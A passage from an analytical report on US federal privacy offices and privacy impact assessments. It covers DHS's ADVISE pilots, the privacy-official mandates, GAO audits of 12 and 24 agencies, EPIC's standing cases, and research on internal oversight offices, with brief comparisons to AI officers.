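The government-wide figure looks oddly low next to the others, though it was close to the goal in OMB's *Fiscal Year 2006 FISMA Report to Congress* of a published PIA for 90% of covered systems. But Housing and Urban Development, like State, reported more than 100%, and its 254% presumably raised the total.

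The 76% partly reflects the Privacy Office's diligence, and an agency that never looked for systems that lacked a PIA would have scored much better. From January 2006, the office made the owner of every system in the department answer six questions about the system and its data, and the office then decided whether the system needed a PIA. The department listed 46 systems that needed one in fiscal 2005 and 143 in 2006, and it expected 188 in 2007.

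Still, those systems were running without PIAs. The department published 25 in fiscal 2006, and each took about six months to write and approve. At 25 a year, 188 would take more than seven years. According to Nextgov's *GAO* (2007), which reports on testimony by a GAO director, the office had completed 71 since it opened.

The official ratings made things worse because they rewarded quantity. Schwartz noted that the next year's report to Congress rated Homeland Security "good" and State "satisfactory" based only on how many PIAs each had finished. State's one-page PIAs helped its rating nearly as much as 30-page ones would have, and they took far less work.

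### ADVISE

While the office worked through its backlog, the department's Science and Technology Directorate was building a data-mining tool called ADVISE. GAO described it as a way for analysts to search large amounts of data for patterns, such as links between people, organizations and events, and display them as graphs. The directorate ran pilots on real personal data without PIAs, and the Privacy Office didn't know.

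The directorate had said publicly that its tests used only fake data, according to Infowarrior's *DHS Data Mining Program Suspended After Evading Privacy Review*, a repost of an August 2007 Wired article. In July 2006 the Privacy Office told Congress that ADVISE was just a tool and would not need a privacy review until somebody attached data to it. But the inspector general found that the pilots had by then been using personal data for about 18 months, according to a news report quoted in Emptywheel's blog post *Did Chertoff Ever Use the DHS Privacy Review Process* (2007).

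That puts the start of the pilots around January 2005. O'Connor Kelly was still in office, with about eight months left in the job, so her successors' weaknesses can't explain how the pilots got started. She had the rank, the expert staff and the freedom to go to Congress, but she couldn't use them on a project she hadn't heard about. The Science and Technology Directorate was not one of the three units GAO found to have their own privacy officers. An officer there might have noticed the pilots, though this is a guess. An AI officer could easily have the same problem with a general-purpose model, which becomes high-impact only when someone starts using it to make decisions about people.

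Auditors made the matter public in February 2007, when GAO (2007) recommended that the department do a PIA of the tool immediately, although GAO believed none of the three uses it had reviewed was fully operational. The department halted the pilots in March. In July the DHS Privacy Office's *ADVISE Report* (2007) confirmed that some of the pilots had used personal data without the required PIAs.

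The department later dropped the $42 million system and turned to commercial software, according to *Analysis Dissemination Visualization Insight and Semantic Enhancement (ADVISE)*, a page by EFF, a digital rights group that had requested the program's records. The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system* reported that the shutdown for privacy impact assessments had made people in the department doubt whether the tool was useful or worth its cost. The review had an effect even though it came two years late, because managers had to justify restarting the pilots once they had stopped. It isn't clear that this did much for the public's privacy, since analysts could presumably run similar searches with the commercial software.

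### What faded and what didn't

O'Connor Kelly resigned in September 2005. Maureen Cooney ran the office as acting chief privacy officer for the ten months the department took to name a permanent successor. Chertoff had also created a central policy office with authority over privacy policy and put Stewart Baker in charge of it. Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, had long argued for flexible government powers. The new privacy officer, Hugo Teufel, started in July 2006. Bamberger and Mulligan describe him as less of an activist for the office's authority, with weak ties to privacy professionals outside government and little privacy background beyond Privacy Act notices and records requests.

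They present this as a decline, and the delays in the office's reports support that view. GAO found that a report had to pass through the policy office, the general counsel, the secretary's office and then OMB. O'Connor Kelly began an investigation of MATRIX, a data-sharing project for state police, after a complaint in May 2004. The project ended in April 2005, and the report appeared in December 2006, too late to change it. Her office also looked into Secure Flight, an airline passenger screening program, and found that a test with commercial data did not match what the government had told the public. The Transportation Security Administration saw draft recommendations in the summer of 2005, but the office did not publish its findings until December 2006.

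Yet the PIAs improved over the same years. GAO compared recent ones with those from two or three years earlier and found that the recent ones had separate privacy analyses of how a program would use data, how long it would keep them and with whom it would share them, while the earliest had none of these. The US-VISIT PIAs were among the first, which makes it hard to treat them as the high point. In December 2006, Government Executive's *DHS privacy office steps up scrutiny of technology projects* reported that Teufel's office was reviewing more than 500 of the short questionnaires and 171 PIAs. The Justice Department adopted Homeland Security's guidance and template almost unchanged.

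Much of this grew out of O'Connor Kelly's work, including the first guidance in 2004 and a stricter version in 2005. Her procedures outlasted her because they were built into templates and the budget process, where a program without a PIA could lose its funding. The office did not keep the independence she had, which depended on Ridge's support and her own reading of an ambiguous sentence in the law. By 2007 the office was producing more and better paperwork but had less freedom to tell outsiders what was wrong.

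Congress tried to restore some of that freedom. The department's 2007 appropriations law barred anyone but the privacy officer from using its funds to change, delay or block the annual report to Congress. A bill introduced in January 2007 would have let the officer report directly to Congress and subpoena records from companies, and would have required the department to tell Congress if it removed the officer. None of these provisions required a secretary to ask the officer for advice. In August 2007 Representative Bennie Thompson complained that Chertoff had never put a plan to use military spy satellites over the United States through a privacy review.

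Bamberger and Mulligan recommend more independence for privacy officers and more privacy staff inside the units that build systems. They concede that the two conflict. An officer who joins a project team and helps it succeed finds it harder to denounce the project later, and people who think of themselves as monitors tend to cooperate less well with the people they monitor. Also, if the privacy officer may take a draft to Congress, the safest course for a program manager is to show the officer fewer drafts.

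O'Connor Kelly told the 2004 House hearing that her office was both inside and outside the department, and that she did not see it as the enemy of the department's mission. Canada's privacy commissioner is outside the departments, reports to Parliament, and can summon witnesses and demand documents even if a minister objects. Homeland Security's privacy officer can attend the meeting where engineers choose a chip, but reports to the secretary, who may favor that chip.

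## 2005 to 2019: a privacy official in every agency, and lawsuits over missing assessments

Unlike Homeland Security, most agencies had no senior official whose main job was privacy. Between 2004 and 2016, Congress and the White House repeatedly told agencies to put a senior official in charge of privacy, and they usually gave the title to someone who already had another job.

### Four mandates

| Mandate | Who had to name an official | What the official could do | Whom the official reported to |
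|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations act for 2005, passed in December 2004 | The 19 bodies the act funded | Assess proposed rules, train staff, sign a statement of how the agency uses personal data | Congress, once a year; no reporting line inside the agency |
| OMB memorandum, February 2005 | Every executive agency | Oversee compliance with privacy law, take a central part in policy that affects privacy | OMB, through a section of the agency's yearly security report |
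| Act implementing the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, August 2007 | Eight departments and intelligence bodies | Investigate the agency's actions, get the material and staff needed | The agency head directly, and Congress |
| Executive Order 13719 and OMB memorandum, 2016 | Executive agencies | Lead the privacy program, with a central part in policy | OMB; regular contact with the agency head, but no direct reporting line |

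None of the four explicitly let the official stop a project.

Congress wrote in the appropriations act that "each agency" must have a chief privacy officer, but GAO interprets this as covering only the agencies funded by that act. These included the Treasury, the Department of Transportation, the Tax Court and the Federal Maritime Commission, but not Defense or Veterans Affairs. Under the provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Privacy and data protection policies and procedures*, the officer's signed statement goes to the agency's inspector general as a benchmark for later reviews.

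OMB's 2005 memorandum created the role of senior agency official for privacy. The Paperwork Reduction Act had already made chief information officers responsible for privacy, so OMB let agencies give the role to the chief information officer or to another official at about the level of an assistant secretary.

The 2007 act was the strongest of the four. It requires the agency head to ensure that decision-makers consult the officer, which the earlier provisions for Homeland Security did not. The officer's duty to advise on new policies covers only efforts against terrorism, but the officer may review anything the agency does. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the officers' reports must also cover the type of advice they gave and the agency's response. This is close to the evidence needed to test whether the officers changed what agencies did. But the officers are reporting on their own work,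 and Congress reduced the required reports from four a year to two in 2014 and one in 2022.

By 2008 one Treasury official, Peter McCarthy, held a separate privacy title under each of the first three mandates. He was also the department's assistant secretary for management and chief financial officer.

In February 2016, FedScoop reported that only a handful of departments had a privacy officer required by law. That month, President Obama signed Executive Order 13719, which required agency heads to designate or re-designate their senior privacy officials and to choose people with the skills to run a privacy program (Federal Register, 2016). OMB's detailed instructions were due in June and came out in September. OMB lowered the minimum rank to deputy assistant secretary, and agencies could go lower still after consulting it, but it asked for officials with privacy expertise and enough standing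 to deal regularly with the agency head. It also wrote that privacy and security were separate disciplines that often need different expertise. This looks like a hint not to give the privacy role to the chief information officer, but OMB did not forbid it. Agencies had 60 days to reassess their choice.

### GAO's audit of 2008

Between September 2007 and May 2008, GAO examined how 12 agencies had organized their privacy work. It sorted the duties in the various laws and memoranda into six categories:

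- PIAs
- compliance with the Privacy Act
- advice on the privacy effects of new policies
- reports on privacy
- redress, meaning complaints and requests to correct records
- training

GAO then asked whether each agency's senior official oversaw all six. The official did so at Homeland Security, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration and the Agency for International Development, but not at the other six agencies.

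| Agency | Senior agency official for privacy | Duties outside that official's oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Chief privacy and civil liberties officer | Redress |
| Treasury | Assistant secretary for management | Redress |
| Commerce | Chief information officer | Privacy Act compliance, redress |
| Defense | Director of administration and management | PIAs, redress |
| Labor | Chief information officer | Privacy Act compliance, redress and, in one part of GAO's report, training |
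| Health and Human Services | Chief information officer | Privacy Act compliance, policy advice, redress |

Of the 12 officials, only those at Homeland Security and Justice held a privacy post that Congress had created for their department. Five were chief information officers, one was a chief information security officer, and the other four had jobs such as general counsel.

The gaps arose partly because agencies assigned privacy duties at different times. After 1974, many appointed Privacy Act officers or made their lawyers responsible for the Act. When privacy impact assessments were introduced in 2002, agencies often assigned them to the chief information officer because they concerned computer systems. OMB then asked for a senior privacy official, and some agencies named one without transferring any of the existing work to that person.

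GAO worried that separate offices might protect the same data differently. At Commerce, a new database could need a PIA from the chief information officer's staff and a public notice from the Privacy Act officer. The senior official for privacy oversaw only the PIA, so if one document listed an outside agency with access to the data and the other left it out, no privacy official was responsible for catching the discrepancy. At Defense, the senior official did not oversee PIAs.

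Defense replied that its arrangement had worked well over time. Labor said that its chief information officer and its lawyers handled the disputed duties jointly, but GAO found no joint structure in the department's written policies. GAO had little basis for saying that either arrangement did harm, because it had not assessed how well the arrangements at any of the 12 agencies worked or whether the agencies obeyed the law. State did as well as Homeland Security on GAO's measure, although State's PIAs were far thinner and its senior privacy post had recently been vacant. Homeland Security's Privacy Office handled all six duties but had still missed the ADVISE pilots. Overseeing all six duties probably helps an official find out what the agency is doing, but it doesn't give the official the time, staff or inclination to object.

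### EPIC and the election commission

Bamberger and Mulligan had found no court challenge to a PIA by early 2008. Later plaintiffs sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets judges set aside unlawful agency action or order an agency to do what it has wrongly failed to do. They also needed standing, because the Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy.

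The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, tested this in 2017. Kris Kobach, vice chair of President Trump's advisory commission on election integrity, had written to every state asking for voter rolls. The letters requested whatever data state law made public, potentially including birth dates, party, voting history since 2006 and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. The commission had not done a PIA. EPIC sued in July, asking the court to stop the collection and order one.

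The trial judge thought that EPIC had standing but would probably lose, because the commission only gave advice and so was not an "agency" that the court could order to write a PIA. In December, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the result for a different reason. *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity* (FindLaw) held that EPIC was unlikely to have standing. Congress wrote section 208, the PIA requirement, to protect individuals, in this case voters, and the judges observed that "EPIC is not a voter". EPIC had spent staff time requesting government records, but the court called that self-inflicted.

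The court also reasoned that an order to stop the collection would have made EPIC less likely to get the document it wanted, because an agency that collects no data doesn't have to produce a PIA. A voter concerned about the data itself would not have had this problem.

Only Arkansas had sent any data, and the commission deleted it unopened. The president ended the commission on January 3, 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

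### EPIC and the census

That same month EPIC changed its bylaws so that it had dues-paying members and could sue on their behalf. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. EPIC sued in November, arguing that the Census Bureau should have assessed the privacy effects before Ross decided.

The government agreed that it owed PIAs covering the question but said they were not due until it mailed the forms in 2020. Section 208 requires a PIA before an agency begins "a new collection of information", and the statute's word for begins is "initiating", which Congress did not define. In February 2019 Judge Dabney Friedrich sided with the government. According to CNN (2019), she suggested in her ruling that EPIC would have had a better argument if it had asked for an assessment instead of a halt to the question.

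Friedrich's reading would let an agency make its decision first and assess the privacy risks afterwards. That is a poor way to influence a decision, and Bolten's 2003 memorandum had told agencies to look for privacy threats early in development. The D.C. Circuit threw out Friedrich's ruling in June 2019, along with the whole case, without deciding when a PIA is due. The appeals court's opinion, reprinted in EPIC's *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, goes roughly like this:

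1. EPIC could not sue on its own behalf, because of the 2017 ruling.
2. It was now a genuine membership group, so it could sue if at least one member had suffered an injury.
3. A missing PIA does not by itself injure anyone's privacy. A plaintiff has to show some further harm, which would ordinarily come from disclosure of private information.
4. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to disclose individual answers, and it is speculation to suppose that the Bureau would break that law because a PIA was late.
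5. Lack of information was no injury either. Congress wrote section 208 to improve agencies' internal decisions about privacy, whereas it wrote the Freedom of Information Act to give the public a right to information.

EPIC objected mainly to the last step. In its petition to the Supreme Court, EPIC argued that people have standing when they are denied information the law entitles them to, and that the Court's own precedents supported this. The law tells agencies to publish PIAs "if practicable", and one of its stated aims is a more transparent government. But section 208's own statement of purpose mentions only privacy, so the judges' reading is defensible, though it leaves almost nobody able to enforce the duty to publish.

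### Why a dam is easier to challenge than a database

Environmental plaintiffs rarely fail at the third step. In a 1992 case, the Supreme Court gave the example of someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam. That person can sue over a missing environmental impact statement without proving that the statement would have stopped the dam. The concrete injury is the dam's threat to the neighbor's land, which exists whether or not the agency prepares a statement.

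The D.C. Circuit did not treat having one's data collected in a database as a comparable injury. It required plaintiffs to link the late PIA to a harmful disclosure, which hardly anyone could do before a disclosure had happened. After a disclosure, an order to write the PIA would be of little use.

The judges also wrote that the principal purpose of a PIA is to improve how an agency stores and shares data, not to deter it from collecting the data. On that view, a privacy officer who uses a PIA to get a question removed from a form is going beyond its main purpose. By contrast, NEPA's impact statements must consider alternatives to the whole project, and lawsuits over them could delay a dam.

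Some plaintiffs might still succeed. A voter in a state that had complied would have had a stronger case than EPIC, because Kobach's letters had said that the commission would publish what the states sent. He later told the court that it would remove identifying details. Standing was in dispute again in the 2025 lawsuits over access to government data.

Someone whose benefits stop because of a faulty AI system would have less trouble showing an injury, since lost money is a concrete injury. The bigger obstacle would probably be that an OMB memorandum requires the AI impact assessment, while a statute requires the PIA. OMB wrote in its 2016 memorandum on privacy officials that the memorandum creates no right anyone can enforce in court, and Obama's order had the same clause.

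### What improved anyway

Without lawsuits, the pressure on agencies came mostly from OMB and GAO. From 2005 senior privacy officials had to fill in a privacy section of the yearly security report, covering their PIA procedures, staff training and their own part in policy decisions. In May 2006 a data breach at Veterans Affairs exposed personal information about 26.5 million veterans and active-duty troops. Two months later OMB told agencies to report every loss of personal data, and in 2007 it asked for plans to stop using Social Security numbers unnecessarily. The figures in these reports could be unreliable. State, for example, reported PIAs for 151% of its systems. But agencies had to look for their systems in order to report on them.

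GAO's follow-up is better evidence because it shows agencies before and after the audit. In August 2008, according to GAO, Defense said it would take no action on the audit. Three years later, GAO verified that the department's senior official oversaw all six duties. By August 2012, GAO had confirmed similar changes at Justice, Commerce, Treasury, and Health and Human Services. Labor refused to make the change. Some of the changes were modest. Treasury met the recommendation by making a deputy assistant secretary the senior official's adviser, to help monitor complaints. But that deputy ran a privacy office, created in March 2008 by merging two units, that gave privacy a full-time senior manager under an official who also ran the department's finances.

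Obama's 2016 order also created the Federal Privacy Council, where the senior privacy officials of 24 agencies meet, chaired by OMB's deputy director for management. The list differs slightly from the CFO Act agencies. It leaves out the Social Security Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which are independent, and includes the National Archives and the intelligence director's office. The Council recommends policies to OMB, shares methods between agencies and advises on hiring and training privacy staff, but it can't order an agency to do anything. It probably helps most in agencies with only a few privacy specialists, but the order shows only what the Council was supposed to do.

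By 2022 all 24 CFO Act agencies had named a senior privacy official, and they generally had written procedures for privacy impact assessments. But GAO found that most of those officials had other main duties.

The Census Bureau's experience shows that the minimum had risen a lot but still guaranteed little. When EPIC sued, the Bureau had a published PIA for each of the six computer systems that would handle census answers, and it reviewed each one at least once a year. Many agencies had not done as much in 2006. EPIC challenged five of the six PIAs. Three of those did not mention citizenship, and the other two mentioned it once, in a box for other personal data, without analysis. The Bureau published an updated PIA that addressed the citizenship question in May 2019, a few days before the appeals court heard the case and 13 months after Ross had announced the decision. The government dropped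 the question in July, after losing at the Supreme Court in a different lawsuit that did not depend on PIAs.

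## 2013 to 2021: why some internal offices gain influence and others stay symbolic

While EPIC was trying to enforce privacy impact assessments through the courts, a few legal scholars were studying what officials can achieve inside an agency without a judge's help. One of them, Margo Schlanger, had led Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties in 2010 and 2011 as an Obama appointee. That office was separate from the Privacy Office that O'Connor Kelly had built. The Trump administration shut down the civil rights office in 2025, as Schlanger wrote in the journal *Democracy*.

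In *Offices of Goodness*, Schlanger (2014) uses the title phrase for offices within an agency that promote a value that limits the agency's main mission, as civil rights limit policing. "Goodness" is a deliberately generic label for the value. Instead of creating such an office, Congress could try to spread the value through the whole workforce with supervision and incentives, or give another agency a say. Privacy offices fit Schlanger's description well, but chief AI officers fit about half of it because they have to promote AI as well as restrain it.

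### Tools for people who cannot give orders

Schlanger listed nine tools in the 2013 draft of *Offices of Goodness*: places in working groups, document clearance, advice, training, program reviews, complaint investigations, outreach, documents such as impact assessments, and reports to Congress.

A place in a working group helps mainly because officials have limited attention. Adrian Vermeule, who reviewed Schlanger's draft for *Jotwell* in 2013, argued that agencies often slight values such as privacy because nobody thinks of them, so one person whose job is to raise them can have an outsize effect. He was more hopeful about her cases than she was. But his argument mostly covers neglect, not cases where an official has already weighed the harm to privacy and accepted it.

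A required sign-off is stronger, because the office can hold up a document until somebody answers its objections. In 2009 the civil rights office at Homeland Security objected to a bulletin on "right-wing extremism", and the department issued it anyway. The department gave the office the job of reviewing its intelligence reports for First Amendment problems only after the bulletin angered Republicans in Congress. The office went on to review thousands of reports. Shirin Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, called this perhaps the office's most significant intervention in national security.

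Advance notice matters for a similar reason. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), which hired its first civil liberties and privacy officer soon afterwards. Schlanger (2015), in *Infiltrate the NSA*, recommended guaranteeing that officer notice of every change that might affect privacy and a chance to comment on it. She also suggested that the agency report to the officer each year on what each surveillance power had contributed. Under a standing rule, colleagues can't easily dismiss an officer's awkward questions as a grab for influence, because asking them is plainly part of the job. Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council staff member, similarly told Schlanger that even staff with the right instincts need an official mandate to take part.

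An office can also gain influence by vouching for a program in public and asking for changes in return, although its approval means little if it approves everything. The NSA's officer can seldom do this because the programs are secret. Complaints and outreach give an office information that program staff might not volunteer, but they don't force anyone to act on it. Former employees of the civil rights office told Sinnar that the border and immigration enforcement agencies stalled when the office asked them about complaints.

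The power to report to outsiders had given O'Connor Kelly leverage over program managers, and Vermeule compared that power to a fire alarm. The civil rights office could use it only in a limited way, because the department, and in some cases the White House, had to clear the office's annual reports and testimony to Congress. If Congress asked an officer about money, the officer had to support the president's budget.

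In 2007 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security's Privacy Office more freedom by writing O'Connor Kelly's practice into law, requiring the office to report to Congress without prior comment or changes from the department or OMB. In January 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, objected to the requirement on constitutional grounds. By 2015 the Obama administration had not made public how it had resolved the conflict.

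### Losing influence, losing commitment

Schlanger warned of "impotence", when colleagues exclude or ignore an office, and "capture", when the office comes to think as they do. Protecting against one makes the other more likely. Bamberger and Mulligan saw the same conflict between staying independent and working inside project teams.

An adviser who depends on invitations also has to choose fights carefully. Schlanger thought appealing to the secretary used up a lot of political capital. Some of her former staff told Sinnar that she avoided it too much, so the office lost whenever another part of the department resisted. One said the office had "zero influence" in most of its policy areas. These anonymous interviewees had presumably lost some of those arguments themselves, and Sinnar credits Schlanger with helping to produce better policies on language access and religious accommodation.

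Schlanger and Sinnar disagree openly about one case, searches of travelers' laptops and phones at the border. Civil liberties groups and some members of Congress wanted agents to have a specific reason to suspect a traveler before searching. The department asked the civil rights office for an impact assessment, which was finished in 2011. The office sided with the border agency on the main question, concluding that a suspicion requirement could harm operations without helping civil rights. The agency agreed that agents should record their reasons for a search.

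Sinnar's main complaint is that the office accepted the security argument based on one sentence about "success stories" and apparently never examined them. She discloses that she co-wrote a report against such searches in 2009, and Schlanger was defending her own decision. Still, anyone can check whether the assessment tested the claims it relied on, and it apparently didn't. The department published it only after a public records request, 18 months after the office had finished it. Recording the reasons for searches was a real change in conduct, but agents could still search anyone.

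The staff's lack of expertise may have contributed. None of the office's first three leaders had a background in national security, and several former employees said that law enforcement agencies didn't respect the office as a result. An office can fix this by hiring from within the agency, but that makes capture more likely. The NSA's new officer, Rebecca Richards, had six staff when Schlanger wrote about her. Richards told Schlanger that she had hired five people from inside the agency, partly because security clearances take months, and only one outside privacy expert. Schlanger recommends hiring from advocacy groups, sending staff to events where outsiders will question them harshly, and creating enough civil liberties jobs across government that an official can make a career of them.

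An office can also retreat into checking that the agency follows the law, which draws little resentment. Schlanger calls the NSA's version "intelligence legalism" and argues in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* that the agency's rules and compliance system fall short of a full evaluation of civil liberties policy. Hundreds of employees checked that the agency followed its rules, but those checks did not assess whether a lawful program's benefits justified the loss of privacy.

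Her best example dates from March 2004, when senior Justice Department lawyers refused to reauthorize the bulk collection of data about Americans' internet communications on the president's authority alone. Four months later, at the lawyers' urging, a surveillance court approved the same collection under a different legal authority. The lawyers had risked their jobs, but the program went on as before, apart from a pause and some supervision by judges.

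### Sinnar's comparison

Sinnar compares the civil rights office with two bodies that have more independence, the Justice Department's inspector general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. For the comparison, she interviewed more than forty people between 2011 and 2014, mostly officials and public interest lawyers. She calls the civil rights office an "internal advisor", which tries to shape policies while officials are writing them. She calls the inspector general an "external reviewer", which investigates programs already running and reports to Congress and the public. The board's mandate covers both jobs.

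| | Homeland Security civil rights office | Justice inspector general | Oversight board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2014 | 104 | About 400 | 7 |
| Yearly budget | Just over $20 million | About $85 million | $3.1 million |
| White House can clear testimony to Congress | Yes | No | No |
| Clearest result | Reviews of intelligence reports for First Amendment problems | FBI stopped demanding phone records with false claims of emergency | Added to the pressure that led Obama to propose ending bulk collection of phone records |

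The inspector general has the strongest record. In 2003 the office reported that officials had indiscriminately labeled immigrants detained after the September 11 attacks as terrorism suspects and held many of them in harsh conditions. The government disciplined prison guards, and some former detainees used the findings to win compensation. Later reports showed that the FBI had obtained phone records with "exigent letters" in cases with no emergency. The FBI had used these letters for years and gave them up after the inspector general exposed them, which is a good reason to credit the inspector general with the change.

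The oversight board's effect is harder to judge. Its chair had been in office for a week when the first story based on Snowden's documents appeared in June 2013. In January 2014 the board published a 234-page report calling for an end to the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. It had examined twelve cases that intelligence agencies presented as successes and found none in which the program had uncovered a previously unknown plot or disrupted an attack. Two months later Obama proposed that the government stop collecting the records in bulk. But he was already under heavy pressure, and the board's two Republican members had dissented from its main conclusions.

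Advisers' successes are harder to see, as Sinnar concedes, so her comparison favors the reviewers. The civil rights office also lobbied with the Privacy Office against letting the National Counterterrorism Center keep vast amounts of data on citizens and residents. They lost, mainly to agencies outside the department, so reforming the office would not have changed the outcome. In 2011, Homeland Security suspended a registration program for immigrants from 25 mostly Muslim countries. The civil rights office claimed some credit, but officials had been considering the change since at least 2006, and new technology had made the program redundant.

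Independence alone doesn't explain the Justice inspector general's success. Inspectors general at State, Defense and Homeland Security had similar legal protection, but they never included individual rights in their annual lists of their departments' main management challenges. The Justice inspector general listed them every year from 2006. Sinnar found that the American Civil Liberties Union's national security press releases from 2001 to 2011 cited the Justice inspector general 94 times, Homeland Security's 4 times and Defense's twice.

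She attributes much of the difference to Glenn Fine, who was the Justice Department's inspector general for a decade and expanded its special investigations unit from five people to thirty, including former civil rights lawyers. After he left in 2011, the post was vacant for a year, and the next inspector general complained that the FBI was slow to hand over records. The office had the same legal powers but finished fewer civil liberties reviews.

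Sinnar doubts that one body can both advise agencies and expose their conduct. After the report on phone records, the board's chair worried that the intelligence agencies would stop listening to the board's private advice. The board's next report, on a different program, was much milder. But the milder verdict may have been correct, since all five members agreed that this program was lawful and valuable.

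### An office as an alibi

Sinnar also raises the possibility that a weak office can do harm. Lawmakers who believe that somebody inside is looking after people's rights may see less need for stronger protection. Congress created several of these bodies in the same laws that expanded surveillance and detention, and some members said that requiring audits by inspectors general had made it easier to pass the Patriot Act's renewal in 2006. Those laws might well have passed anyway, so it's hard to know how often weak offices have this effect.

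She has better evidence that an office can drift toward its agency's mission. The civil rights office held meetings with Muslim, Arab and South Asian communities to hear complaints about counterterrorism policies. When the Obama administration made preventing violent extremism a priority, the office began using its contacts for that too, and by 2012 it claimed a "pivotal role" in the department's effort.

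Congress encouraged this. At a 2010 hearing, Representative Jane Harman pressed witnesses on whether meetings with communities had stopped any attacks. Schlanger replied that her office handled civil rights and didn't develop sources. Harman told her, "This is not just a feel-good exercise." The office had become useful to people who had often ignored it, but some Muslim groups came to distrust the government's program.

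### How a complaints office becomes proof of fairness

The sociologist Lauren Edelman had found a similar pattern among private employers. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, all of which outsiders could see. Edelman called these symbolic structures, which signal compliance whether or not they work.

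For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman and colleagues interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside organizations. They found that these handlers tended to treat a claim of discrimination as a management problem, such as a personality clash, and to try to restore good working relations. According to Sinnar, Edelman thought these professionals often cared more about civil rights than the executives who hired them did, but that their place in management limited what they could do.

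The courts then began to rely on the same structures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked, so employers in effect helped define the law that was supposed to constrain them. Judges did this most often when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal question depended on something judges couldn't observe directly.

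Government auditors who check documents are in a similar position to those judges. But an agency gains less from impressing an auditor than an employer gains from impressing a judge, because auditors can only make recommendations.

### Two views of privacy work in companies

Bamberger and Mulligan, who also wrote the radio chip comparison, were more hopeful about companies. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed corporate chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. These officers said they had moved beyond legal notices and consent forms and were trying to meet customers' expectations. They credited the Federal Trade Commission, which can punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them in advance, and state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. An officer could tell executives that nobody knew exactly what was illegal,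 and that breaking the law could be expensive and embarrassing.

*Privacy on the Ground* (2015) added interviews in Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. It found that privacy officers were most influential in Germany and the United States, where they had staff throughout the business and access to senior management. Companies in France and Spain tended to treat privacy as a matter of satisfying specific legal requirements.

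Ari Waldman, a law professor, asked whether the chiefs' commitment reached the people who build products. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers, other technologists and lawyers who drafted privacy notices. Many of the technologists understood privacy narrowly, often equating it with notice or security, and privacy played little part in their design work. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he applied Edelman's theory, arguing that companies used privacy officers, training and impact assessments as symbols of compliance. *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on interviews and internal documents, described how company routines can lead even employees who care about privacy to help collect data.

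The findings differ partly because the researchers talked to different people. Leading privacy officers will tend to describe better programs than the average company has, and may overestimate their own influence. An engineer may not know that a privacy officer stopped a feature before it reached the design team. So both accounts could be accurate, even about the same company. Neither set of interviews measured whether customers were harmed less.

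Scholars also disagree about vague law. Edelman and Waldman think it lets companies decide for themselves what counts as compliance, while Bamberger and Mulligan think it makes executives nervous enough to listen to an expert. Vagueness probably helps the privacy officer if an outsider with the power to punish examines what the company did. Otherwise, the company can probably settle for paperwork. Federal agencies get detailed instructions from OMB but are rarely punished for following them badly.

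### Six predictions

These accounts differ much more on how often internal offices succeed than on what helps them succeed. They imply the following list, though none of them includes it, and each item can be tested against the records of privacy and AI officers.

1. Offices change more projects when a rule guarantees them notice before the agency commits money. Recorded design changes should then cluster in the projects that an officer saw early. If late reviews change designs just as often, timing matters less than these authors think.
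2. A required sign-off works if program staff can't go around it and the officer sometimes refuses. An officer who has approved every request unchanged for years is probably symbolic, unless earlier drafts show that staff fixed the problems before asking.
3. Officers have more influence if they can go to Congress or the public without clearance from the people they criticize. Agencies where officers have that freedom should drop or alter more projects than similar agencies where they don't.
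4. Influence depends on a supporter with power over the program, such as an agency head, a committee of Congress or a court. It should shrink when the supporter leaves, even if the post and the procedures stay. If it holds up, routines matter more than patrons.
5. Officers stay committed if their colleagues outside the agency and their likely next employers value that commitment. Dual-hatted officials, and those whose careers depend on delivering programs, should therefore object less often than full-time officers in comparable agencies.
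6. If overseers check only whether a post or document exists, agencies will improve their posts and documents and little else. Audit results should then get better without any rise in the number of projects that agencies change, delay or drop. If both rise together, symbolic compliance explains less than Edelman and Waldman suggest.

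## 2021 to 2022: the audit of 24 agencies' privacy programs

GAO's 2008 audit covered 12 agencies. In March 2021, at the request of senators from both parties, GAO began an audit of all 24 CFO Act agencies, and it published the results in September 2022. The privacy impact assessment was 20 years old by then, so the results give a fair idea of what happens to a designated official and a mandatory assessment once agencies are used to both.

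### How GAO graded the agencies

GAO chose ten practices from OMB's rules and National Institute of Standards and Technology guidance, and collected each agency's written policies on them. An agency met a practice if its documents covered every element, partly met it if they covered at least one, and did not meet it if they covered none. A second analyst reviewed each rating.

| What the agency's documents had to cover | Agencies that met the practice, of 24 |
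|---|---|
| How to write, review and update PIAs | 24 |
| Privacy officials' role after a data breach | 24 |
| A plan for the privacy program | 23 |
| Privacy Act notices | 22 |
| Coordination with information security staff | 22 |
| Privacy officials' review of IT budgets | 16 |
| Regular checks that privacy safeguards still work | 14 |
| Privacy officials' role in approving systems | 12 |
| Privacy officials' role in hiring and training | 11 |
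| A strategy that states how much privacy risk the agency will accept | 10 |

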